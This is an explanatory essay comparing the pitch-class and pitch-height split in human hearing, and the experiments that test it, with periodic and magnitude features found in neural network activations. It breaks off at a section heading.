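# Do trained networks separate periodic category from magnitude, as hearing separates pitch class from pitch height?

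## Pitch class, pitch height and periodic features in networks

Listeners judge tones as higher or lower in pitch, and the American National Standards Institute defines pitch as a single scale from low to high. Deutsch, Dooley and Henthorn (2008), in *Pitch circularity from tones comprising full harmonic series*, contrast this definition with what musicians have long known, that tones an octave apart, such as A3 and A4, sound strongly alike and share a letter name. Psychologists call this octave equivalence. Hearing researchers therefore describe pitch by two attributes, pitch height, which rises steadily with frequency, and chroma, which repeats every octave. A3 and A4 have the same chroma but different heights.

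Trained neural networks, such as language models and music generators, also contain repeating patterns. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied a language model whose internal numbers for months and weekdays lie around circles. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found repeating patterns for whole numbers in every language model they examined, with the strongest at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Like a tone, a whole number then seems to have one property that repeats, its last digit, and one that does not, its size. Whether the likeness goes deeper is harder to say, and stating the question precisely requires some geometry.

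### The pitch helix

Frequency is the number of times a sound wave repeats in a second, in hertz (Hz). An octave is a doubling of frequency. The step from 220 to 440 Hz is one octave and so is the step from 440 to 880 Hz, although the second covers twice as many hertz. Since equal musical steps are equal ratios, a logarithm gives the natural position of a tone:

p = log₂(f / f_ref)

Here f is the frequency of the tone and f_ref is any fixed reference frequency. With a reference of 220 Hz, p is 0 for A3, 1 for A4 and 2 for A5. A semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, adds 1/12 to p and multiplies the frequency by about 1.059.

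The pitch helix is a spiral that gives each position p a point in three dimensions:

(r cos 2πp, r sin 2πp, hp)

The first two coordinates trace a circle of radius r and complete one turn per octave, so the angle 2πp is the chroma. The third coordinate is pitch height, and the spiral rises by h per octave. All the As lie on one vertical line. From directly above, the spiral looks like a circle, which a teaching notebook from AudioLabs Erlangen presents as the chromatic circle of music theory.

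Idson and Massaro (1978), in *A bidimensional model of pitch in the recognition of melodies*, credit the helix to the mathematician Moritz Wilhelm Drobisch, whose treatise *Über die mathematische Bestimmung der musikalischen Intervalle* came out in Leipzig in 1846. The helix became a subject for experiment in 1964, when the psychologist Roger Shepard used computer-generated tones with a clear chroma and an uncertain height to argue that no straight scale could adequately represent perceived pitch. Shepard (1982), in *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch*, treated the simple helix as the first of several approximations. He went on to a double helix, and then to versions of it in four and five dimensions, to capture musical relations that the simple helix misses.

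What the helix predicts about likeness depends on its proportions. If distance in the figure stands for unlikeness, then two tones Δp octaves apart lie at a distance

d = √[(2r sin πΔp)² + (hΔp)²]

The first term is the straight-line distance across the circle, and the second is the climb in pitch height. With r = h = 1, the circle contributes nothing from A3 to A4 and the climb contributes 1, so the distance is 1. From A3 to A♯3, a semitone, the distance is about 0.52. From A3 to D♯4 (about 311 Hz), a tritone or half an octave, the distance is about 2.06 because the tones are on opposite sides of the circle. Tones an octave apart are therefore closer than tones a tritone apart, even though their difference in pitch height is twice as large. A large enough h reverses this order.

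| Interval above A3 | h = 0.25 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semitone (A♯3) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Tritone (D♯4) | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Fifth (E4) | 1.94 | 2.02 | 2.26 | 2.61 |
| Major seventh (G♯4) | 0.57 | 1.05 | 1.91 | 2.80 |
| Octave (A4) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

*Distances on the helix with r = 1.*

The octave is closer than the tritone when h² < 4r² + h²/4, which means h must be below 4r/√3, or about 2.31r. Idson and Massaro derive a stricter prediction from the two-part view of pitch: two notes exactly an octave apart should sound more alike than two notes somewhat less than an octave apart. For the major seventh, which is one semitone short of an octave, this holds only when h is below about 1.30r. In the column for h = 3, the five intervals are in the same order of distance as on a straight scale, with the octave the most distant, although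 the spiral is still far from straight. A helix alone is therefore very little evidence of what people hear. The relative weight of height and chroma has to be measured, and it need not be the same for everyone. Krumhansl and Shepard (1979), in *Quantification of the Hierarchy of Tonal Functions Within a Diatonic Context*, found that height counted for more among less musical listeners.

The row for the fifth shows one of the relations that the simple spiral misses. In Western music, the fifth is among the notes most closely related to the starting note and the tritone is among the least, but with r = h = 1 the spiral places the fifth nearly as far from the starting note as the tritone.

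### Chroma and pitch class

Chroma is an angle on a circle and can take any value. A tone of about 453 Hz falls halfway between A4 and A♯4, and its chroma is 15 degrees past that of A. Shepard describes complex tones that vary continuously along a straight dimension of height and a circular dimension of chroma. A pitch class, by contrast, is one of the named steps on the circle, such as all the Cs or all the F♯s. Standard Western tuning has twelve pitch classes, 30 degrees apart, and the 453 Hz tone belongs to one only after rounding to A or A♯. Other tunings divide the circle into a different number of steps.

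Many writers use "chroma" and "pitch class" interchangeably. Deutsch and colleagues, for example, give "tone chroma" as another name for pitch class. This matters little for music in a fixed tuning. It matters more for networks, because a network could reliably mark twelve categories of note with twelve unrelated signals. It would then have pitch classes but no circle joining them, and no way to represent a tone that falls between two classes.

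### Periodic features in networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Text or sound first becomes a sequence of short units, called tokens, and at every layer the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the sequence. Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, examined the music generator Jukebox, whose main decoder has 72 layers with 4,800 numbers in each activation. Training determines how the network computes each layer's activations from the previous layer's, and nobody assigns a meaning to any particular number.

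An activation can be treated as a point in a space with 4,800 dimensions. A subspace is a smaller set of directions within that space. For example, two directions at right angles span a plane, and projecting an activation onto that plane gives a pair of coordinates. If x is the activation and the columns of a matrix U are the chosen directions, the coordinates are Uᵀx.

Whole numbers make the plainest example of what such a plane might hold. Any whole number n can take the form

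n = 10q + r

where r is now the remainder on division by 10, which is to say the last digit, and has nothing to do with the radius of the helix. For 47, q is 4 and r is 7. The numbers 7, 17, 27 and so on leave the same remainder and form a residue class, the counterpart of a pitch class. Now suppose that along two directions the activation for n contains cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10). Each step from one number to the next then turns the point by 36 degrees, so that 7, 47 and 107 all land at 252 degrees, and 9 sits beside 0. This is a periodic feature, or Fourier feature, with a period of 10.

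Suppose also that a third direction represents magnitude, as a quantity proportional to n that does not wrap round. It depends on n and not just on q, since 48 is larger than 47 although both have four tens. Together, the three coordinates form the same helix as pitch, with n/10 in place of p. Yagi and colleagues fit a formula of the same family to the activations of music generators, but let the radius vary along the axis.

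The parallel is loose in places. An octave doubles the frequency, while a turn of the number circle adds ten. There is also no reason to expect only one circle. Fu and colleagues report dominant periods of 2, 5 and 10 together, and a feature with a period of 2 is just two opposite points, for even and odd, rather than a circle. The remainders on division by 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7. A network could therefore carry full information about last digits without a circle of period 10 in its activations.

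### Probes and interventions

Researchers don't know beforehand which plane to look at, but they can search for it with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations. To look for a period of 10, a researcher can fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is as close as possible to cos(2πn/10), fit a second set for the sine, and then test both on activations not used in the fitting. Feucht and colleagues trained such pairs on addition problems, one for each period up to 150. Fu and colleagues instead used a classifier that predicts a number's residue class from its activation. The sine and cosine probes recover a position on a circle, like chroma, while the classifier recovers a category, like pitch class, and can succeed even when there is no circle.

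A successful probe of either kind shows that the information can be read from the network, but not whether later layers use it. Feucht and colleagues warn that probes do not always find features that affect the output.

To settle that, researchers turn to interventions: they change part of an activation and see whether the output changes as predicted. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by adding a vector to an activation, in one version at an input word such as the name of a month, and in another at the final position, from which the model produces its answer. Feucht and colleagues swap instead. They take the activation x from one prompt and the activation x′ from another, and exchange only what lies in a chosen subspace:

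x_new = x + U(Uᵀx′ − Uᵀx)

Everything outside the subspace stays as it was. In the paper's example, x comes from a question about two months after April, and x′ from a question about six months after October. If the subspace holds the starting month, the model should count two months from October and answer December.

With numbers, the same operation can separate category from magnitude. Suppose we replace only the last-digit plane in an activation for 47 with the one from 39. The result has the magnitude of 47 and the last digit 9, a combination that no whole number has. If later layers read the digit from the plane and the approximate size from the line, the output should become 49. If the output stays at 47 or becomes nonsense, the description of a circle plus a line is wrong somewhere, or at least the network does not use it in that way.

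Hearing researchers faced the same difficulty, because the frequency of a pure tone fixes both its chroma and its height, so every pure tone lies on the helix. Deutsch and colleagues made tones that lie off the helix by combining several harmonics and weakening the odd-numbered ones, at one, three and five times the fundamental frequency. This raises a tone's height without changing its chroma.

### What a circle in a plot leaves open

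Do trained networks separate periodic category from magnitude, as hearing separates pitch class from pitch height? The question matters in practice to people who interpret networks, because their evidence often begins with a plot. A researcher collects the activations for the twelve months, plots them along the two directions in which they vary most, and sees a ring. The ring alone does not establish that the network represents the year as a cycle and reasons by moving around it.

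The ring supports neither conclusion by itself. Repeating patterns can come from the data without marking any category that a simple probe could read. Fu and colleagues found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in counts of how often each number occurs in a body of text, with no network involved. A network can also have a circle but do its arithmetic elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B, the language model that Feucht and colleagues studied, places the months on a circle, but when asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only then converts 14 into February. An engineer who turned the month circle to correct a wrong answer might well be changing something the addition step doesn't use.

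## How listening experiments separate pitch class from pitch height

When a listener calls two pure tones alike, we can't tell from the answer whether chroma or height was responsible. To separate the two, some hearing researchers have built artificial tones in which one attribute changes while the other stays fixed. Others have used ordinary tones and chosen comparisons in which any effect of height should cancel out.

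### Shepard tones

Each tone Shepard used in 1964 combines ten sine waves, called partials, spaced an octave apart, so a Shepard tone on C contains only Cs. A fixed bell-shaped curve, called the envelope, sets the strength of each partial, so those in the middle of the musical range are strongest and those at either end are barely audible. To go from C to C♯, the experimenter moves every partial up a semitone and leaves the envelope where it is.

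With p again for position in octaves, the sound wave at time t is

s(t) = Σ A(p + k) sin(2π · f_ref · 2^(p+k) · t),  k = 0, 1, …, 9

where A is the envelope. Adding 1 to p turns each partial into its upper neighbour. The sum loses its lowest partial and gains one at the top, but A is close to zero in both places, so the tone is practically the same as before. Only the fractional part of p, which is the chroma, still makes a difference to the sound. Height becomes vague because the bulk of the sound stays in the same frequency region. Take a Gaussian envelope with a standard deviation of one octave, centred on the range of the ten partials. During a full trip round the circle, the average position of the partials, weighted by their strength, then moves by less than a thousandth of a semitone.

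Shepard played such tones in pairs and asked whether the second was higher or lower than the first. He divided the octave into ten equal steps rather than the usual twelve for simplicity, as Cohen, Lamoureux and colleagues note. Listeners tended to hear the tones move in the shorter direction around the circle. This tendency weakened as the tones moved further apart, according to a 2010 article on pitch circularity in Acoustics Today. At half an octave, both directions are equally long, and rising and falling judgments were equally common across pitch classes and listeners. When the tones are played in steady upward steps, the scale seems to climb forever, with C♯ above C, D above C♯ and eventually C above B, although the sound returns to its starting point after a full octave.

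The even split at half an octave is an average across listeners who differ consistently. One listener may reliably hear a particular pair as rising while another hears it as falling, an effect known as the tritone paradox. Cohen, MacKinnon and Swindale (1994), in *The tritone paradox revisited*, tested 18 musicians and nine non-musicians and found a significant bias in 83% of the musicians and 33% of the non-musicians. Many people therefore still hear some pitch height in a Shepard tone.

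Shepard tones are good evidence that people can judge the direction of a pitch change without a definite height, but weaker evidence that A3 and A4 on a piano sound alike. The partials of a Shepard tone are an octave apart, so a step from C to D can be heard as every partial moving up two semitones or down ten. A listener who linked each partial to the nearest one in the next tone would give Shepard's circular judgments without hearing octaves as alike. The tones' spectra also form a circle, which a computer would recover by comparing them without any model of hearing.

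### Height that rises while chroma stays fixed

Around 1990, the hearing researcher Roy Patterson also showed that height can change while chroma stays the same. He started with a tone made of 20 harmonics of 100 Hz (100, 200, 300 Hz and so on) and gradually weakened all the odd-numbered ones together. As they weaken, the height climbs smoothly from that of a 100 Hz note to that of a 200 Hz note. Once they are about 20 decibels weaker, they are effectively gone, and the remaining harmonics (200, 400, 600 Hz and so on) form the full harmonic series of the note an octave up.

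Patterson's tones move from a note to its octave without passing through the notes between, which is impossible on a single scale of pitch. They lie between the turns of the pitch helix, so representing them requires the whole surface of a cylinder, on which a tone can move straight up as well as around.

Deutsch and colleagues used the same effect to build circular twelve-tone scales from tones that each have a full harmonic series. They lowered the fundamental frequency in semitone steps and weakened the odd harmonics by a further 3.5 decibels at each step. After eleven steps the odd harmonics were 38.5 decibels weaker, and the lowest tone sounded as though it had moved up an octave. Sixteen listeners judged all 132 ordered pairs in each of two such scales, and both scales proved circular. Circularity therefore doesn't depend on the octave-only spectrum of Shepard's tones.

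An experimenter can also change only the height of a Shepard tone, by holding the partials still and sliding the envelope. If the envelope slides down while the partials move up, the tone seems to rise continuously but ends clearly lower than it began. This would be hard to produce if pitch had only one underlying scale.

### Ratings of ordinary tones

A more direct approach is to play two ordinary notes and ask how similar they sound. Allen did this in 1967 and found octave equivalence among musicians but not among non-musicians, and Krumhansl and Shepard's later findings agree. *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music, Drives the Emergence of Chroma Equivalence* (Grasse and Tata, 2026) contrasts the early difference between musicians and non-musicians with later research that found no significant correlation with musical ability.

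Part of the difficulty is that listeners must rate similarity in pitch class and in pitch height on a single scale. In 1982 Howard Kallman found that octave effects were small or absent, and that they appeared only when the notes presented covered a narrow range far from the comparison note. When notes differ widely in height, people seem to use most of the scale to rate height.

Researchers can go beyond single pairs of tones with multidimensional scaling, which places tones in a space so that the distances match the rated differences as closely as possible. Ueda and Ohgushi applied it to pitch in 1987. But Giordano warned in *Beware of circles*, a post to a mailing list for auditory researchers, that popular scaling algorithms can, in fairly common circumstances, produce a circle or a sphere even when the data contain neither.

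Jacoby, Undurraga and colleagues (2019) ran a better-controlled rating experiment in *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing*. They played US adults pairs of short melodies, with the last two notes of the second melody moved down by 10, 12 (an octave) or 14 semitones, and compared the rating for 12 with the average of the ratings for 10 and 14. If likeness fell in a straight line with distance, the two would be equal. If it fell steeply at first and then levelled off, the rating for 12 would be slightly lower than the average, so a higher rating is evidence of octave equivalence. The 33 musicians rated the octave 1.12 standard deviations above the average of its neighbours, and the 24 non-musicians rated it 0.53 above. Non-musicians therefore do show octave equivalence, although a less careful experiment could easily miss it.

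### The three-range task

Wagner, Sturdy and colleagues (2022), in *Pitch chroma information is processed in addition to pitch height information*, tested whether people use chroma when height is no longer useful. The 140 student participants heard pure tones and had to learn by trial and error when to click a button. Training used the twelve notes from C4 to B4 over 432 trials, and the screen showed "correct" or "incorrect" after each click. The loudness alternated between two levels so that participants could not use it as a clue.

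The groups differed only in which six notes counted as correct. In the three-range group, these were the middle six, with three wrong notes on either side. In the two-range groups, they were the lower or upper half of the octave. Everyone then heard all 36 notes from octaves four, five and six, without feedback.

| Training in octave four | Rewarded notes | Octave five, if listeners follow chroma | Octave five, if listeners follow height |
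|---|---|---|---|
| Three ranges | D♯ to G♯ | Most clicks for D♯ to G♯ | Few clicks anywhere |
| Two ranges, lower half | C to F | Most clicks for C to F | Few clicks anywhere |
| Two ranges, upper half | F♯ to B | Most clicks for F♯ to B | Many clicks everywhere |

*Predictions for the test in the three-range and two-range tasks.*

The number of ranges matters because a single boundary is enough to solve a two-range task. A listener can click for anything high and apply the same rule in octave five, where everything is high. The three-range task needs a rule closer to "neither too low nor too high", which is harder to maintain by height alone, and the students did find this task harder to learn.

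Comparing the middle six notes of an octave with the outer six also cancels any steady effect of pitch height. With the notes numbered from 0 to 11, both sets average 5.5, so a steady rise or fall in clicks with height affects them equally. In a two-range task, the sets average 2.5 and 8.5, so the same trend looks like a preference for a category.

Wagner and colleagues excluded two students with absolute pitch and three who never learned the task, which left 135. In octave five, the three-range group clicked more for D♯ to G♯ than for the notes below (p = 0.02) or above (p < 0.001). The two-range groups responded according to pitch height. Students trained to click for the upper half of octave four clicked more for C5 to F5 than for the right answers in octave four, even though C4 to F4 had been wrong answers. In octave six, the three-range pattern was much less clear, and the clicks may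 have just declined as the notes got higher.

The group kept favouring the middle of octave four, which suggests that it was not simply going by height and shifting "the middle" to suit the wider range. A listener doing that would also favour D♯5 to G♯5, the exact centre of the 36 test notes, but would stop favouring the middle of octave four. An earlier version of the experiment, which tested only neighbouring octaves and included a group with the rewards reversed, gave the same outcome.

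The final phase gave weaker support. Participants received feedback again, and the upper octaves had either the same correct notes as octave four or the opposite ones. If people hear octaves as alike, the opposite pattern should be harder to learn. The difference narrowly missed significance in octave five (p = 0.051), and there was no difference in octave six. Jacoby and colleagues also failed to reproduce the earlier version in pilot experiments, for reasons nobody has identified. The task is probably the clearest demonstration that people can switch between height and chroma, but its success seems to depend on unknown details.

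### Infants and singers

If octave equivalence appears before much musical experience, training can't be the whole explanation. In 1984 Laurent Demany and Françoise Armand let three-month-old French infants get used to certain notes and then changed them. Infants respond more strongly to what they find new. These infants responded less when notes moved by an octave than when they moved by other intervals, so they apparently heard the octave as less of a change. By three months, though, most infants have heard a lot of singing, speech and music.

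Jacoby and colleagues studied people whose musical experience differs much more, the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon. Their villages had no electricity or running water when the researchers visited. Tsimane' melodies use few distinct pitches within a small range, and their music appears to lack group performance and harmony. The main experiment compared 43 Tsimane' participants with 38 musicians and 41 non-musicians from the United States.

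Participants heard two pure tones and sang them back. The tones came from eight frequency ranges between 60 and 11,500 Hz, and most people can comfortably sing only about an octave, so participants usually had to move the tones into their own range. A participant who heard 800 and 900 Hz could sing 200 and 225 Hz, which keeps both the chromas and the interval. Singing 160 and 180 Hz keeps the interval but changes both chromas. For each tone outside the singer's range, the researchers subtracted the heard pitch from the sung pitch, in semitones, and discarded whole octaves, so a remainder of zero meant that the chromas matched.

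Both US groups produced zeros far more often than chance, musicians more so than non-musicians. The Tsimane' did not exceed chance (p = 0.75), but they did preserve intervals as frequency ratios and, like the US participants, lost accuracy at very high frequencies. Their singing fits a helix with a radius r near zero, which is close to a line on a logarithmic scale, so a logarithmic sense of height can exist without a measurable circle of chroma.

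The difference persisted across several checks. The more accurate half of the Tsimane' participants, who were about as accurate as the US non-musicians, still showed no chroma matching. Using tones with harmonics, sequences of three notes, or spoken feedback after each attempt did not change the result. Among US participants, people who matched chroma more often when singing also showed a larger octave effect in the melody ratings (r = 0.59), so the two tasks seem to measure the same ability.

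The main remaining doubt is whether singing reveals what the Tsimane' hear. They were also much less likely than US participants to reproduce the exact pitch of notes within their own range. They may hear octaves as alike but have trouble turning an absolute pitch into a sung one, a possibility that Jacoby and colleagues accept. Evidence from a task without singing points to some shared sensitivity. McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations of musical intervals*, found that for Tsimane' listeners too, simultaneous notes with simple frequency ratios tend to merge into one sound. The octave has the simplest ratio, 2 to 1. But this merging doesn't show that listeners treat two separate notes as interchangeable.

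### Animals

Experiments with animals can rule out the influence of human music. In *Do rats (Rattus norvegicus) perceive octave equivalence?*, Wagner, Toro and colleagues (2024) played four notes, E6 to G6, to 40 female rats over 20 daily sessions. A rat could earn food by putting its nose into a feeder within ten seconds after each note. The researchers then added all twelve notes of octave seven, without reward. The notes an octave above the rewarded ones, E7 to G7, have the same average pitch height as the other eight, so the design is balanced in the same way as the three-range task.

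The 39 rats in the analysis responded more to the octave counterparts than to the other new notes (p = 0.002). The fitted odds of a response to the other notes were about a fifth of those for the octave notes at the louder of two sound levels, and about 60% of them at the softer level. The rats' responses to the original notes and to their octaves did not differ significantly, but with this sample size that is poor evidence that the two sounded the same. The researchers also recorded the loudspeakers and confirmed that any unwanted overtones were too faint for a rat to hear. A 1943 experiment probably failed on this point, because distortion may have let its rats hear the octave during training.

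Results from other species are mixed. Budgerigars failed a version of the task in 2019, as black-capped chickadees had earlier. Both species learn their calls from others, so vocal learning is not enough to produce octave equivalence. Starlings failed a different test, but so did people. Among mammals, studies of two macaques and one dolphin found evidence of octave equivalence, while common marmosets showed none in a test modelled on the infant experiment.

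### Innate or learned

The physical argument that octave grouping is innate starts from harmonics. A voice at 220 Hz also contains 440, 660, 880 Hz and so on, which include every harmonic of a voice at 440 Hz. The higher note contains half the harmonics of the lower one, more than any other higher note could. An ear adapted to voices might therefore group octaves without training. Wagner and colleagues suggest that this explains the contrast between mammals and birds, since mammal calls tend to have clearer harmonics.

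But their own human data do not follow the overlap closely. A note an octave and a fifth up shares a third of the lower note's harmonics, while a note two octaves up shares only a quarter, so the octave and a fifth should sound the most similar after the octave. The three-range group showed no sign of this. Overlap also can't act directly in these experiments, because they used pure tones, which have no harmonics to share. At most, it shapes hearing beforehand, through evolution or a lifetime of listening to voices.

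The second route is a form of learning, which arguments about music can easily overlook. The laboratory rats had heard no human music, which counts against a purely musical origin. But they had grown up hearing other rats, whose audible calls have harmonics. Raising rats without such sounds could tell the two routes apart, and Wagner and colleagues point out that such developmental studies are possible.

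The Tsimane' hear harmonic voices every day but don't match chroma when they sing, so hearing such voices doesn't seem to be enough. Josh McDermott, the senior author of the singing study, told MIT News that there may well be a biological predisposition towards octaves, but that it doesn't seem to be realised without exposure to octave-based music. His view fits the evidence better than biology or exposure alone. It explains why US musicians show the effect more strongly than US non-musicians, and it is compatible with the infant results, since infants might have an early sensitivity that fades without use. But the support for it comes largely from one society, tested by singing, and one experiment with rats.

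### Task, stimuli and training in networks

For the study of networks, the dispute over origins matters less than how the method of measurement affected the results. Wagner and colleagues found either a line or a repeating pattern in the same twelve notes, depending on where they set the boundaries between right and wrong answers. Shepard had already proposed that special intervals matter when people interpret tones musically, and that a straight scale can account for the likeness of tones close in frequency. Marjieh, Griffiths and Jacoby have since offered an explanation for the varied results, in a preprint first called *Musical pitch has multiple psychological geometries* (2023) and later *Composite Representations Lead to Multiple Geometrical Approximations to the Structure of Musical Pitch* (2025). They propose that a representation with several components can look like different shapes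 in different experiments. Likewise, a network's activations for 47 might look more like a point on a line when the question is which number is larger, and more like a point on a circle when the question is about last digits.

The inputs need as much attention as the task, because a ring in a network's activations could merely preserve a pattern the inputs already contain. The acoustic structure of Shepard tones is already circular, and the written numbers 47 and 57 both end in the character 7. Training matters too. Grasse and Tata report that, in audio networks, exposure to music and training on a musical task can have different effects on chroma.

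The balanced comparison can be applied to networks almost unchanged. To test for a period of 10, a researcher can compare the activation for 47 with those for 56, 57 and 58. If 57 is closer to 47 than the average of its two neighbours is, a steady effect of magnitude can't be the reason. The shared final digit could still explain the result, so the test also needs numbers in another form, such as words in a language that doesn't build its number names from tens.

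## How brain recordings separate the two and control for shared harmonics

A listener's response, such as a click or a sung note, comes late in hearing, after attention, memory and the task have influenced it. Brain recordings can measure earlier stages, even when listeners have no task. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which show where activity occurs well but when it occurs poorly. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields just outside it. Both track brain activity from one millisecond to the next but locate it only roughly.

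Each method therefore tests for a different kind of separation between chroma and height. Researchers might find the two in different parts of the brain with fMRI, or at different times with MEG. They can also test whether the same neurons respond to notes an octave apart. Neurons could be tuned this way even if the brain represented chroma and height in the same place and at the same time.

### Two regions for two kinds of change

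The best-known result comes from *Separating pitch chroma and pitch height in the human brain* (Warren, Uppenkamp and colleagues, 2003), which used fMRI to compare changes in chroma with changes in height. Roy Patterson, a co-author, had previously changed height alone by weakening the odd harmonics. Changes in chroma specifically activated an area in front of the primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sound, while changes in height activated an area behind it. Scientific American reported that the study had ten listeners, but it swapped the two locations.

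Warren and colleagues propose that the front areas track a stream of information, such as a melody, while the rear areas help to tell one sound source from another. This would let a listener notice that a man and a woman are both speaking and still follow the words. The proposal is plausible, but the experiment was small, and it compared responses to changes in chroma with responses to changes in height. An area that responds when chroma changes may not respond alike to A3 and A4, which share a chroma. Height is also hard to change in isolation. Fading the odd harmonics while keeping chroma fixed changes the tone's spectrum too, so the rear areas might be responding to the spectrum rather than to height.

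*Intracortical myelination in musicians with absolute pitch* describes a stricter test for musicians who can name a note without a reference. C4 and C5 should produce separate peaks of activity in the primary auditory cortex, where neighbouring neurons prefer neighbouring frequencies, but the peaks should coincide in a true pitch-class area. Researchers could also test whether the overall activity patterns for C4 and C5 are more similar in that area than in the primary auditory cortex.

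Later fMRI work suggests the division is less clear. Lin, Imada and colleagues (2018), in *Incongruent pitch cues are associated with increased activation...*, note that earlier studies had found either distinct or overlapping activity for height and chroma. In their experiment, people judged whether pairs of altered Shepard tones rose or fell, and in some pairs chroma and height moved in opposite directions. The researchers excluded five of the 21 listeners for making too many errors when the directions agreed. The other 16 followed chroma in 94% of the conflicting pairs, but they would have given the same answers by linking each partial to its nearest neighbour.

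The areas in front of and behind the primary auditory cortex were both active in every condition. This doesn't contradict Warren and colleagues, since every pair changed both attributes. When the two attributes conflicted, activity rose mainly in the right frontal lobe, which suggests that settling on one direction involves more than the auditory areas.

### Adaptation and the dip at the octave

Neurons that have just responded to one sound respond less to a similar one. Briley, Breakey and Krumbholz (2013), in *Evidence for Pitch Chroma Mapping in Human Auditory Cortex*, used this effect, called adaptation, to test whether notes an octave apart engage the same neurons. Each trial began with a 1.5-second sound, the adapter, followed immediately by a quarter-second sound, the probe. The more the two sounds engage the same neurons, the smaller the EEG response to the probe should be.

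The adapter and probe were 0.5, 1 or 1.5 octaves apart. The response should grow with separation if the neurons respond to pitch height, but dip at one octave if they respond to chroma, because sounds 0.5 or 1.5 octaves apart are on opposite sides of the chroma circle. Those two separations average one octave, so the researchers could compare the response at one octave with the mean of the other two, as Jacoby and colleagues later did with melody ratings.

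Participants watched a subtitled film while the sounds played. Ten people heard complex sounds and nine heard pure tones, including four who heard both. The complex sounds were noise with a pitch. The researchers made them by adding a delayed copy of a noise to itself and repeating the process 16 times. A delay of 8 milliseconds gives a pitch of 125 Hz, roughly that of the probe. The spectrum of this noise has peaks at the harmonics of its pitch, much like that of a voice. The researchers varied the probe's pitch slightly from trial to trial so that the brain would not adapt to the probe itself.

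The complex sounds produced the predicted dip. The response at one octave was smaller than the mean of the responses at 0.5 and 1.5 octaves (p < 0.001).

### The shared-harmonics confound

Shared harmonics alone could produce a dip like this. As with voices, a complex sound contains every harmonic of the sound an octave above it, whereas the harmonics of two sounds half an octave apart don't coincide. Neurons that respond to single frequencies but not to pitch would therefore adapt more at the octave than at the half-octave.

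Briley and colleagues controlled for shared harmonics by using the ear's limited ability to separate high harmonics. The cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns vibration into nerve signals, acts as a row of filters, each responding to a band of frequencies. These bands widen roughly in proportion to frequency, while harmonics stay evenly spaced, so the filters can pick out individual harmonics only up to about the tenth. Those are called resolved harmonics. Above them, several harmonics fall into each filter, and activity across the row is nearly uniform, with no peaks that two sounds could share.

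The researchers removed everything outside the band from 800 to 3,200 Hz. An adapter at 62.5 Hz, an octave below the probe, kept only its 13th to 51st harmonics, all of them unresolved. An adapter at 250 Hz, an octave above the probe, kept its fourth to 12th, most of them resolved. Only the higher adapter therefore had clear peaks that could overlap with those of the probe. Steady, low-pitched background noise masked any tones that distortion in the ear might have created below the band.

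The dip was about as large with unresolved adapters as with resolved ones (p = 0.87 for the difference). Ten listeners are too few to show that the two dips were equal, but a dip caused entirely by overlapping peaks should have largely disappeared with unresolved adapters. The response was larger at 1.5 octaves than at 0.5 with resolved adapters (p < 0.001), but not detectably so with unresolved ones (p = 0.50). In the unresolved condition, the response therefore varied with chroma but showed no measurable effect of height.

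The control leaves one kind of overlap in place. A 125 Hz sound repeats every 8 milliseconds, and so also every 16, as a 62.5 Hz sound does. A sound half an octave below 125 Hz repeats about every 11.3 milliseconds, and its repetitions soon fall out of step with those of the 125 Hz sound. Nerve cells that fire in time with the waveform would therefore fire at a shared interval for sounds an octave apart, even when no single harmonic stands out. Kim and Knösche (2017), in *On the Perceptual Subprocess of Absolute Pitch*, suggest that octave equivalence arises from this kind of timing. Whether to call the overlap another confound or the origin of chroma is partly a matter of definition, but in either case it is present in the sound before the cortex processes it.

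Similarity at the right period is also not enough to show that a network has formed a category, because many numbers ten apart share digits or tokens, as octave notes share harmonics. Briley and colleagues used the right kind of test by keeping the octave and removing the overlap in harmonics, but their control depends on the human ear. A network that receives sound in narrow frequency bands could still pick out harmonics that the cochlea blurs together, so the same sounds would no longer control for shared harmonics.

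### Chroma or consonance

Octaves also sound pleasant, or consonant, while half-octaves sound harsh. To check whether this difference caused the dip, Briley and colleagues tested 12 new people with seven pitch separations. The fifth and the interval one semitone wider than an octave are the most useful, because the results expected from consonance are the opposite of those expected from chroma.

| Semitones apart | Interval | Consonance | Distance across the chroma circle (largest = 1) |
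|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tritone | Dissonant | 1.00 |
| 7 | Fifth | Perfect | 0.97 |
| 9 | Major sixth | Imperfect | 0.71 |
| 12 | Octave | Perfect | 0.00 |
| 13 | Octave and a semitone | Dissonant | 0.26 |
| 16 | Octave and a major third | Imperfect | 0.87 |
| 18 | Octave and a tritone | Dissonant | 1.00 |

*Separations in the second experiment. The larger the distance between adapter and probe, the larger the expected response.*

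If consonance mattered, the response should be small at the fifth and large at 13 semitones, whereas chroma predicts the reverse. The results followed chroma, and consonant and dissonant intervals did not differ significantly (p = 0.23). These results weaken the case for shared harmonics a little further. The third harmonic of a note almost coincides with the second harmonic of the note a fifth higher, so harmonic overlap predicts a smaller dip at the fifth, at least with resolved sounds.

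The researchers then fitted the helix to the responses:

P = a|sin πΔp| + bΔp + c

Here P is the size of the response and Δp is the separation in octaves. The first term is proportional to the distance across the chroma circle, the second to the difference in height, and c is a constant. This differs slightly from the straight-line distance on the helix because the two terms are added directly. The formula accounted for 92.7% of the variance with resolved adapters and 78.5% with unresolved ones. The chroma term was significant for both (p = 0.006 and p = 0.020), and the height term only for the resolved adapters, as in the first experiment. However, a formula with three adjustable constants will usually fit seven averages well, so the percentages matter less than the dip appearing again in new listeners.

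### No dip for pure tones

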